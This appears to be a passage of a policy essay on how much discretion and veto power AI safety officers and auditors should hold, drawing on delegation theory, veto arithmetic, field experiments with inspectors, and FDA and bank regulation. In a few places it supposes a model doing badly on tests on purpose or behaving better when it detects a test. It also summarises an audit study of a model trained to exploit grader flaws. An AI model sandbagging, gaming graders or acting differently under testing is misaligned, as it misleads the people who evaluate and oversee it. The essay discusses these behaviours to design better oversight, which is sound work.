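With a bias of 0.1, the officer is free to use her own judgment on four models in five, and nearly all the benefit comes from letting her use what she knows. With a bias of 0.4, she is free to do so on only one model in five, and the floor is about 10% better than the fixed rule. A board therefore loses little by writing a fixed rule if it suspects a strong bias, but a great deal if its officer is nearly unbiased.

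According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that no other menu of decisions does better under these assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek found that simple limits are also best in a wider range of cases, if the expert and the rule-maker want similar enough things.

At a bias of 0.5, the floor reaches the middle of the scale. The officer never wants to go above it, so it is now the same as the fixed rule. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that delegating a single decision has no value once the bias is this large, but that linking two decisions can restore some. Suppose the officer is equally lenient about safeguards for biology and for cybersecurity. If the two levels must add up to 1 and she chooses the split, she can only be more lenient about one by being stricter about the other. The combined loss is then 1/12 whatever her bias, compared with 2/12 for two separate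 fixed rules. A company could imitate this by fixing the total weeks of testing and letting her divide them between the two dangers.

### A ceiling for an over-cautious auditor

An auditor who fears blame for an epidemic may prefer a level of safeguards that is *c* above the right one. By the same algebra, she should then be free to choose any level up to a ceiling of 1 − *c*, and the expected loss is *c*² − 4*c*³/3. The ceiling is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.6 for a bias of 0.4. In practice, a ceiling might let her hold Heron for up to two months or demand any safeguard on a published list, but nothing beyond that.

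Some discretion only lets people be stricter, as when OpenAI's board committee demands more than the company's thresholds require. This sets a floor on strictness, which corrects a lenient officer. Unlike a ceiling, it doesn't restrain an over-cautious auditor, who never wants to go below the floor and so has, in effect, full discretion. Before choosing a limit, the board needs some idea of which way the person is likely to lean. An employee with shares in the company probably leans towards release, and an auditor who fears a lawsuit probably leans towards caution.

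### When the board does not know the bias

Suppose the board thinks the officer's bias is 0.1 and sets the floor at 0.1, but her bias is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.1017, which is higher than under a fixed rule. If the board instead sets a floor of 0.4 for an officer whose bias is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0267. Compared with the best floor in each case, trusting her too much adds 0.027 to the expected loss, while trusting her too little adds 0.018. A board that is unsure of the officer's bias should therefore lean towards a higher floor. If biases of 0.1 and 0.4 were equally likely, the best floor would be about 0.29, a little above the average bias of 0.25.

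The board might try to learn officers' bias by offering them a choice of terms and seeing which they pick. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that this can help, but that a single limit for everyone is best if the rule-maker is averse enough to large errors. A single limit would also be convenient for auditors, because companies with similar models would face the same one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop another assumption about what the board knows. Their rule-maker has no idea how often each level will be the right one, so she judges every arrangement by its worst case. For a bias of up to 1/2, they find that no fixed limit beats full discretion, whose worst loss is *b*². A floor at *b* has the same worst loss and does better on average in Holmström's setting, so their result gives the board no reason to avoid one.

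They do find that a lottery can improve the worst case. In their example, adapted to a lenient officer with a bias of 1/2, the officer must apply a level of 3/4 one time in three and may otherwise choose any level up to 1/2. This reduces the worst loss from 1/4 to 3/16. But the lottery treats like cases differently, which would be hard to defend to a company whose model got the stricter draw. Another of their results, which is easier to use, is that a rule-maker who knows only the largest bias the expert might have should design the arrangement for that bias.

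Some officers would want the same outcome whatever they found. An officer who wants every model released with as few safeguards as possible will always choose the floor, so the board learns nothing from her choice. For such cases, *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) recommends that the expert make a proposal, which the rule-maker can only accept or reject in favor of an outside option. For Heron, the officer would propose a set of safeguards, and the board would either accept them or keep the model off the market.

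### Mistakes, effort and tempting compromises

An unbiased officer can still be too unreliable to deserve much discretion. If her estimates of *s* are typically off by 0.3 and she acts on them directly, the average loss is 0.09, and the board would do slightly better to apply the fixed rule instead. More reliable tests therefore strengthen the case for discretion. So does an officer who allows for the uncertainty in her estimates by staying nearer the middle of the scale when the evidence is weak.

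Her knowledge also takes effort to acquire. In Ball and Gao's own model, the expert begins with no more information than anyone else and has to decide how hard to investigate. Freedom encourages her to investigate, since learning the right answer is of little use if she cannot act on it. They also find that forbidding the decision she would make if she had learned nothing can help, especially when her bias is small. If Heron's officer never commissioned another laboratory study, she would probably settle for a middling set of conditions. If that option were forbidden, she would have to find out whether Heron needed light safeguards or heavy ones. But a study may be inconclusive, as Anthropic's long biology trial was, and she would then have to choose something she knew was probably wrong.

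Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, reach a related conclusion for a different reason. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may be tempted to convict of manslaughter as a compromise, so judges tell them not to unless they agree that manslaughter is what happened. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the evidence can take only a few forms, the best set of permitted decisions leaves out such compromises. "Release with a warning to users" could easily become a compromise of this kind, because it lets a reviewer record her doubts without delaying the release.

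### Losses that are much worse on one side

The assumption that fits AI worst is that overly light safeguards do no more harm than overly heavy ones. Suppose errors on the light side do *k* times as much harm, with everything else unchanged. The best floor for a lenient officer then rises from *b* to *b*√*k*. An officer with a bias of 0.1 should have a floor of 0.3 if light errors are nine times as harmful. If they are 81 times as harmful, the floor reaches 0.9, the highest level she would ever choose, so she has no discretion left.

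The same bias of 0.1 caused very little loss in the table above, but with catastrophic losses it is enough to justify a rigid rule that gives most models far more protection than they need. An officer with no bias would need no floor, however large *k* was. A company that wants to avoid rigid rules for dangerous models therefore has a strong reason to spend money on making its officer independent.

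Even this version probably understates the harm from weak safeguards, because it treats a small shortfall as a small harm. Security that is almost good enough to keep thieves from copying Heron's weights may fail completely. If the full loss occurs as soon as safeguards fall short, an officer who is always slightly too lenient causes that loss every time. The case for a high floor is then even stronger, but the exact formula no longer applies.

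### How many people should hold a veto

Adding reviewers is another way to deal with an unreliable officer. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare organisations to electrical circuits in which each part is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the reviewers are in series, a project needs everyone's approval, so fewer bad projects get through but more good ones are rejected. If they are in parallel, one approval is enough, so more projects of both kinds are approved.

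In a simple example, three reviewers judge independently, and each would block a safe model 10% of the time and pass a dangerous one 30% of the time. If any of them can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three pass it, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But a safe model also needs all three to pass it, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9³), so they would block 27.1% of safe models.

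| Who can block a release | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| A majority of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 65.7% |

The best arrangement depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1% of 10,000 models are dangerous, replacing a single reviewer with three veto-holders stops about 27 more of the 100 dangerous models, but it also blocks about 1,693 more of the 9,900 safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 62 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

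A company that can afford three reviewers should compare giving each a veto with using a majority vote, since a majority vote misses fewer dangers and makes fewer false blocks than a single reviewer. Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote only if a missed danger is more than about 127 times as bad as a false block. If it is less than about six times as bad, the company should block a model only when all three reviewers agree.

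AI releases could easily produce these ratios. Suppose one missed danger in ten leads to $500 billion of damage, for an average of $50 billion per missed danger. If a false block costs $1 billion, the ratio is 50 and the company should use a majority vote. If a false block costs only $100 million, because the engineers can answer the objection and launch three weeks later, the ratio is 500 and each reviewer should have a veto. Making blocks shorter and easier to resolve therefore strengthens the case for letting one person impose them.

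If a missed danger is more than about 2,700 times as bad as a false block, then by this arithmetic the best policy is to block every model without reviewing it, because even three vetoes miss too many dangerous models. Someone who believes the stakes are that high should ask for better tests before asking for more vetoes.

In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz work out how many approvals a committee of any size should require. A simple majority is best if the members are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and approving every project would break even on average. The committee should require more approvals if bad projects are common or costly and its members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the membership. So if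 three reviewers each have a veto, a company that adds a fourth should not assume that she needs one too.

Reviewers also behave differently when they know others will check the same model. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers in series should each set a lower bar than reviewers in parallel. Lowering the bar is sensible up to a point, since it avoids some false blocks. But if each of the three veto-holders lowered her bar so far that she passed 67% of dangerous models, together they would miss about 30%, no better than one careful reviewer.

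Requiring everyone's approval and letting anyone veto are equivalent in theory, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, but under the veto rule a reviewer who objects has to make sure the others hear about it.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, it will be taken too often, even if all of them are honest and care only about the common good. The person who thinks best of the action will go ahead, and she is the one most likely to have overestimated it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who in 1859 imported a few rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done so, and it took only one who thought it harmless. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated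 what the item was worth.

AI companies face the curse in this original form. If five companies each have a model as dangerous as Heron, the least worried one decides whether the public is exposed to that danger.

When any reviewer can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Suppose that releasing Heron would have a net benefit of 1 on some scale, and that each reviewer's estimate of that benefit has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single reviewer would wrongly conclude that the release was harmful about 16% of the time. If four reviewers each had a veto, the chance that at least one would block the release would be about 50%, even though none of them was biased or careless.

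The reviewers can begin by sharing their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, each can ask whether she would still block Heron if she knew that all the others wanted to release it, because her veto changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much this reasoning should raise a person's threshold for acting. In their example, where the true value also varies with a standard deviation of 1, someone who shares the power to act with one other person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. If she shares it with three others, the threshold is 1. For a veto the signs are reversed, so each of four reviewers should block Heron only if her estimate is below −1.

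Few reviewers could do this calculation about a real model. A simpler remedy is to defer to the group, for instance by majority vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the simulations, a majority vote did almost as well as a decision-maker who knew the true value. Even letting the tallest person decide removed most of the loss, because one person's errors are not biased in either direction. The curse is therefore a reason not to give several people vetoes, but a much weaker reason not to give one to a single well-chosen officer.

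Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deference. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials who had access to the papers. A critic's essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. The original paper offers two possible explanations for the historical record: people may remember the dissidents who were right better than those who were wrong, and past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that a tendency to act alone was a useful correction.

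That second reply applies to AI companies too. If the whole company wants to launch Heron, its reviewers have probably all become biased towards approval, and the extra caution from several vetoes may bring the decision closer to the right one. But nobody would know whether this correction was too large or too small.

### Shared evidence and chosen officers

The veto arithmetic assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but Heron's reviewers would probably all read the same Capabilities Report. If the model had done badly on the biology tests on purpose, it could mislead all three. Suppose that for half of all models the reviewers rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, and that they judge the other half independently. Three vetoes then miss about 16% of dangerous models instead of 2.7%, and block about 19% of safe ones instead of 27%. Compared with a single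 reviewer, the two extra vetoes now stop half as many additional dangerous models and block half as many additional safe ones, so the break-even ratio is still 62. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that majority voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

The company could give the reviewers different evidence by having one study the biology, another attack the safeguards and a third read the logs from internal use. This makes their mistakes more independent, but it also weakens the case for a majority vote. If only the second reviewer has seen the safeguards fail, her colleagues have no good reason to outvote her. People who examine the same evidence should vote, but specialists who examine different dangers should probably each have a veto over their own subject, with the same pass mark for every model.

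A deeper problem with Holmström's model is that it assumes the person who writes the rules wants the right level of safeguards. Anesi and Seidmann describe a standard result they call the Ally Principle, which is that rule-makers prefer to appoint experts who want nearly what they want. If a chief executive would like safeguards 0.2 lighter than the right level, his ideal officer has a bias of 0.2 and no floor. From his point of view she makes no errors, but the public bears a loss of 0.04 on the average model. A floor at 0.2 would reduce that loss to about 0.029, but he has no reason to write one, so it would have to come from a legislature or from a board that does not share his preferences.

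A company that can choose its auditor will probably pick a lenient one. The board or legislature should therefore base the floor on the most lenient auditor the company is allowed to hire, regardless of the profession's average bias.

A secure veto would give the officer some bargaining power against such a chief executive. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study a proposer who needs a veto-holder's approval but does not know what she will accept. Under reasonable conditions, his best offer is to let her choose anything between the status quo and his own preferred outcome, and she often gets the outcome she likes best. Heron's officer could then choose the conditions of release, even if formally she could only say yes or no.

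## Field experiments on the discretion of inspectors and officials

In the delegation model, the right amount of discretion depends on an official's bias, accuracy and knowledge, but the model does not show how large these are in practice. Researchers have tested the effects of these traits among pollution inspectors and auditors in India, food inspectors around Seattle and government buyers in Pakistan. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people or factories to different arrangements, so the arrangements probably caused the later differences between the groups.

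### Officials who knew more than the rules

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From a sample of 960 factories, they randomly chose about half and roughly doubled how often those were inspected. They also required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, which took away the inspectors' usual freedom to decide where to go.

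The extra visits achieved little. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers, they brought some factories from just above the legal limit to just below it, but pollution hardly fell at the others. Inspectors found many more factories above the limit or twice the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because they had already been visiting the worst offenders often. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half the factories less than once a year and the ones they most suspected up to ten times. The regulator punished only extreme violations, so an average factory had little to fear even from daily visits.

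The experiment changed both the number of visits and who chose them, and no group of factories got extra visits that the inspectors could direct. The researchers therefore used a mathematical model, fitted to the experiment's results, to estimate the effect of letting inspectors choose. They concluded that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The model assumes that the regulator directs its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effect of discretion when inspectors have other aims.

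The inspectors were mainly free to choose where to look. Heron's safety officer has a similar choice when she divides her testers' time among biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Giving each danger the same number of weeks would resemble the random visits, since testers would have to stay on a danger that looked remote even while Heron was behaving strangely in another area. The Gujarat result is a good reason to let her move testers, but it doesn't support letting her choose the pass mark, because the inspectors did not set the pollution limits.

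A safety officer with discretion over what to test should still run some tests that aren't chosen on suspicion. If she looks only where she expects trouble, she will never learn how much she misses elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues found that the pollution regulator they studied had poor information, because it had to judge a year of pollution from a couple of spot checks lasting about half an hour each.

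Officials in Punjab, Pakistan, also did better with more freedom, though for a different reason. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) studied 600 procurement officers who bought ordinary supplies, such as stationery, for government offices in 26 districts. Before the government paid for a purchase, the Accountant General's staff checked the paperwork, and some of them held up approvals until the end of the financial year. The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, some a bonus for good performance, some both and the rest neither. Officers with more autonomy had some cash to spend without prior approval, and the checkers could ask them only for the documents on a fixed list.

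Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality, and it helped most where the checkers had been slow. Bonuses had little effect overall but worked where the checkers were prompt. A bonus can make an officer bargain harder, but a supplier who expects to wait months for payment has little reason to lower his price.

The rule fixing the list of documents increased the officers' discretion by reducing the checkers'. A similar rule might help Heron's safety officer if an executive kept sending her findings back for more evidence. The company could list in advance what a finding must contain, and any finding that met those requirements would go to the board.

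The Punjab researchers concluded that checks before purchase were probably doing more harm than good in many places, and recommended rigorous audits afterwards instead. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, their summary of the work, also warns that more autonomy might attract dishonest officers in the long run, which a short experiment would not reveal. Checking afterwards suits office supplies because the government loses only money when an officer overpays, and can discipline the officer. It also suits a temporary hold on Heron, because the board can lift a mistaken hold, but it does not suit the release of Heron's weights, because nobody can recall them.

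### Exact limits and false reports

The rules gave Gujarat's private pollution auditors very little discretion. They measured named pollutants against numerical limits and reported in a standard format. Each team needed people with set qualifications and could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, but the factories chose and paid the auditors.

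Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared auditors' readings with measurements that independent engineers took soon afterwards. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the engineers', so the auditors seem to have invented many readings that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

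The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the audit terms for about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers rechecked one in five readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

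False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at once and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new terms, so the reform did not work merely by bringing in more honest firms. Some cheating continued under the new terms, with 39% of the auditors' soot readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

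Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the money and report as before, and one whom factories can still choose has a reason to be known as lenient even if someone occasionally checks her work.

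The factories responded to truthful audits by polluting less, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator issued a closure warning or disconnected utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory polluted at more than ten times the limit. About 30% of eligible factories filed no audit in a typical year, although they could legally be closed for this, and they may have included some of the worst polluters.

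Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did. The cases differ in important ways, since METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, whereas Gujarat's auditors competed to sell audit reports. Even so, a very precise threshold for Heron would not protect the public from an auditor who wanted to be hired again, because she would know exactly which number to report.

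Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because few organisations can examine an advanced model. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is costly, and their reasoning would apply to learning a developer's test software as well as a firm's accounts. Even with only three qualified auditors, taking the choice away from the company would stop it from dismissing the one it disliked.

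### Food inspectors who disagreed

Food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, work for the public health department, so restaurants neither choose nor pay them. They also have a detailed code to apply. According to the Cato Institute, the department revised the code in 2005 and put the critical violations, roughly half of all possible violations, on a checklist.

The inspectors still disagreed 60% of the time when pairs of them visited the same premises and recorded violations separately. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports this result from an experiment in which the county randomly assigned half of its inspection staff to peer review for 16 weeks. The pairs discussed their differences after recording the violations. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016) also reported the 60% figure on behalf of the department.

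That figure may sound worse than it is, because an inspection covers many items. Suppose a form has 50 items and two inspectors differ on each item just 2% of the time. The chance that they agree on all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so they would disagree on at least one item in 64% of visits. Two reviewers of Heron's safeguards could likewise differ on several tests and still agree that it should not launch. They could also disagree about the launch after agreeing on every test, so a company should record both kinds of disagreement.

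The staff used the differences to find the parts of the code that caused trouble, and wrote guidance on them in weekly meetings. Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors did alone. Peer-reviewed inspectors cited 17% to 19% more violations and varied less from one another. Ho and Becky Elias, who worked for the county's food programme, told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

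Citing more violations and agreeing more often does not prove that the inspectors became more accurate, because no one had an independent record of what was wrong in each kitchen, as the engineers in Gujarat did for each chimney. The extra citations could include trivial faults that a sensible inspector would have ignored. The two groups also worked for the same department, so the inspectors outside the programme may have picked up some of its lessons, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

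In this case, discussion made the lenient inspectors stricter. At an AI company where nearly everyone wants to launch, it might make a strict reviewer more lenient. The safest part of the procedure for Heron to copy is therefore having each reviewer write down her finding before she hears the others'. The company should keep that first version. If reviewers with doubts nearly always change their minds and confident ones never do, the board has some evidence that reviewers are being pressured in the meetings.

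### Choosing a remedy

Discretion improved results for the Gujarat inspectors and the Punjab buyers because they had information that rules did not reflect and distant checkers did not have, and because their own interests did not conflict too much with the job. The Gujarat auditors also knew a good deal, or could easily have found out, but their clients rewarded them for hiding it. The King County inspectors had no such motive, yet they still disagreed with one another when judging the same kitchen.

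The Gujarat auditors and the King County inspectors already had detailed rules, but the auditors still filed false reports and the inspectors still disagreed with one another. The rules still helped. The King County code tied the inspectors' disagreements to specific requirements, and the numerical limits in Gujarat let the researchers identify false reports. If the law in Gujarat had required only that a factory be "acceptably clean", an auditor who passed a filthy one could have defended the decision as a difference of opinion.

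Incentives helped when the official could change the result and someone else could measure it. Both conditions held for the Gujarat auditors under the new terms. In Punjab, a slow checker could keep the official from changing the result. Many of Heron's release judgements would fail the second condition, because nobody can independently measure whether the model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. An auditor paid a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer on those judgements would learn to predict the reviewer's opinion. The company could reasonably tie an auditor's pay to facts that a second team can reproduce, such as how often an attack gets past the filters, but not to her final judgement.

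Peer checking is a good, inexpensive remedy for honest differences in judgment, but it would probably have failed among Gujarat's auditors under the old system, because two auditors who both depended on factories for work could have agreed on the same false reading. A board worried about its safety officer therefore needs to find out what is wrong before it chooses a remedy. If she gives in to pressure, she needs secure employment and someone to recheck her facts. If she and her colleagues are independent but inconsistent, they should review the same evidence separately. If her judgment is sound but an executive keeps delaying her, the board should limit the executive's power to do so.

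### Few releases and rare disasters

These experiments worked because the officials made thousands of decisions and the researchers could count the results. AI companies make few release decisions. If six of them each release a major model about every 110 days, they make about 20 such decisions a year. If 1% of those models were dangerous enough to block, one would appear every five years on average.

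Suppose researchers want to test whether a new arrangement reduces the share of dangerous models that auditors miss from 30% to 10%. They would need about 60 dangerous models under each arrangement to meet the usual statistical standards, and collecting them would take about 600 years. They would also have to know which models were dangerous, but a company that blocks a model rarely finds out whether the model would have caused a disaster.

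The outcomes were also mostly averages, such as the price of supplies or the number of violations per inspection. Averages are a fair way to judge a purchasing system. If autonomy made 99 officers in 100 buy 9% more cheaply and led the other to steal his whole budget, the government would still come out about 8% ahead. For AI releases, one decision in a hundred could matter more than the other 99 combined. An arrangement that made officers faster and more accurate on ordinary models could still be bad if it made them slightly more likely to pass a model that starts an epidemic.

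The experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether a safety officer should have a veto, and none of them gave anyone a new power to block something dangerous. They are better evidence on the many smaller judgements made before a release, such as grading answers to biology questions, deciding whether an attack on the safeguards succeeded and judging whether the testers tried hard enough. These judgements are much more like inspecting a kitchen than a veto is. If two reviewers separately make each judgement, ten judgements on each of 20 models a year would give the companies 200 comparisons. If reviewers truly disagree 30% of the time, that is enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about six percentage points.

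### How often AI evaluators agree

Anthropic was defending its own work in its dispute with METR over the February 2026 Risk Report, so the dispute cannot show how often two equally independent reviewers would disagree about a safety argument.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer to what King County did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim of getting high scores from the software that graded its answers, including by exploiting that software's known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

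Four teams and one model are far too few to estimate how often auditors agree, and the result may reflect differences in the teams' access more than in their judgement. If two auditors disagree about Heron and only one has seen its training data, the company should give the other the same access before concluding that auditors are inconsistent.

The experiment also had a known right answer, which King County lacked. Without one, two auditors who agree may both be wrong, especially if Heron behaves better whenever it detects a test. A regulator could copy the method by preparing a few models with hidden faults and sending them, along with some harmless ones, to every auditor it licenses. It would learn how often each auditor missed faults and raised false alarms, without waiting for a disaster. The auditors should not know which models are trials, since the Gujarat auditors became more accurate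 when they expected a check. Disguising the trials would be difficult if an auditor sees only a few models a year and knows the companies well. Planted faults may also be easier to find than unintended ones, so a good score would be more useful for comparing auditors than for predicting how many real dangers they would catch.

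## Written reasons, review, appeal and personal liability

Testing an auditor on models with planted faults could show how often she is wrong in general, but not whether she was wrong about Heron. To correct a single wrong decision, other people have to know her reasons, and one of them needs the power to reverse it. It may also help if she has something to lose by deciding carelessly. These safeguards are forms of what Davis called checking, and drug regulators, bank examiners and aircraft makers have relied on them for decades, with mixed results.

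### An official who overruled his reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys makes patients' muscles produce a shortened version of the protein they lack. In 2023 reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended against approving it. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for biological products, approved it anyway for four- and five-year-olds.

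In a *Center Director Decisional Memo* dated June 2023, Marks set out where he agreed with the reviewers and where he didn't. He accepted their view of the therapy's safety and manufacture, and that a trial of 41 boys had shown no clear benefit in the group as a whole. But treated boys aged four and five had gained 4.3 points on a movement scale, against 1.9 for those on a placebo, and their gains seemed to correlate with higher levels of the new protein. This evidence was thin, because Marks had protein data on only eight treated boys of that age and nobody had planned to analyse them separately. He argued that a greater risk of wrongly approving a therapy is acceptable when a disease is severe, has few treatments and does irreversible damage while patients wait. An outside committee had voted eight to six for approval.

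Marks made the approval conditional on a larger trial, which missed its main goal. After a year, the treated boys had gained only 0.65 points more than those on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sarepta nevertheless asked the FDA to widen the approval. Three review teams and two senior officials wanted to refuse, according to BioPharma Dive. In a memo quoted by MedCity News, the reviewers wrote that the results were a reason not to grant full approval, even for the youngest boys.

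Marks overruled them again in June 2024, in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*. He relied on secondary results, such as a 0.64-second improvement in the time treated boys took to get up from the floor. He gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, apart from those with certain mutations, and conditional approval for those who could not. Only eight patients who could not walk had taken the therapy in the trial he cited, and he acknowledged that safety data on them was limited.

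In 2025 the FDA investigated the deaths from liver failure of two treated boys who could not walk. That November it withdrew approval for such patients and added a prominent warning for everyone else (FDA, 2025).

Because Marks gave his reasons, critics can test them and question him about apparent inconsistencies. In 2023 he thought comparisons with patients outside a trial were unhelpful because the disease and its treatment vary so much. Yet in 2024 he counted it in the therapy's favour that six patients who could not walk had declined less than a group of 54 patients in a separate study. He may have a good explanation, since this comparison was only one part of his evidence.

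But the memos did not protect the patients. Having to explain his decision did not reduce Marks's power to approve the therapy. The consumer group Public Citizen called both approvals ill-advised in *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) and urged the FDA to change how it resolves such disputes.

The deaths don't show whether Marks was wrong about patients who can walk, for whom Elevidys is still on sale. BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027* reported that Sarepta had found a lasting benefit in 25 such patients aged 8 to 12. The company compared them with patients outside its trials, a method he had distrusted in 2023.

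### What the companies have to write down

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name an owner for every important decision and record how it was made. Before the owner decides, someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the result would challenge the plan in writing. The record would show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that names anyone who overrode a warning but not the person who gave it, so that junior staff can object safely.

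They also want proof that someone can stop a model. A company would have to show that it has used this power or tested it in front of outsiders, or admit that it has done neither. For Heron, a test might mean ordering engineers to cut off all its internal users one afternoon and timing how long they take. The number of models a company has stopped is hard to interpret, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant reviewers or careless work beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more revealing. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the idea.

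The proposal can fail if staff write up the challenge after the decision, because the file then records an objection that never had a chance to change the decision. It can also fail if an owner who ignores good advice faces no consequences.

Marks's memos meet much of this standard, since he signed each decision and answered the reviewers in writing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires less. OpenAI commits to recording the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and, for major launches, to publishing its own reasoning, which it may summarise or redact. But the framework does not require the chief executive to record why he rejected the group's advice, or to tell the public that he did. If he released Heron against that advice, OpenAI would publish its case for launching and keep the group's case for waiting in an internal file, and nobody would have had to answer the group's reasons. OpenAI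 could fix this by requiring him to reply in writing to each of those reasons before the launch.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can at least see which internal criticisms of a Risk Report the executives chose not to act on. In each report, Anthropic also discusses whether certain internal deployments since the last one still seem reasonable given what it has learned. This review is useful, but the two executives who approve the report may be judging their own decisions.

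### Bank examiners and the limits of their criticism

Bank examiners inspect a bank regularly and tell its managers what to fix, ideally long before its depositors are in danger. American examiners call their formal criticisms "matters requiring attention". A bank that neglects them risks a lower rating or a legal order. Regulators can issue such an order against an "unsafe or unsound" practice, a phrase that Congress never defined.

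In October 2025 two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed defining when a bank's practice is unsafe or unsound. The practice would have to depart from prudent standards and either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely to harm them or the deposit insurance fund if it continued. The proposal limited formal criticisms in a similar way, with an exception for violations of banking law. Examiners could still make suggestions, but the bank could ignore them. The regulators argued that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. The definition would also give a bank something specific to cite when it disputed a finding.

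One objection is that bad management often does no measurable harm until it is too late to correct. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open criticisms from its examiners, many of them about governance and risk controls. The two agencies' proposal would not have applied to the bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, but a similar rule might have kept its examiners from making some of those criticisms. People who favour a narrower standard think the examiners made so many criticisms that the most dangerous problem did not stand out, and that they were too slow to force the bank to fix it.

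Both sides could be right, because being allowed to criticise is different from being allowed to compel. The early signs of trouble with Heron might be missing logs or an alarm that nobody answered. At OpenAI, the early sign was strange traffic between agents. If a safety officer could raise only problems likely to cause severe harm, she would have had to ignore that traffic. A company could reasonably let her block a release only for severe dangers, but still let her demand a written answer about much smaller ones.

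Examiners can also be too lenient. Before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, the Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this case and would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that those decisions can be reviewed too.

### Who could appeal, and how quickly

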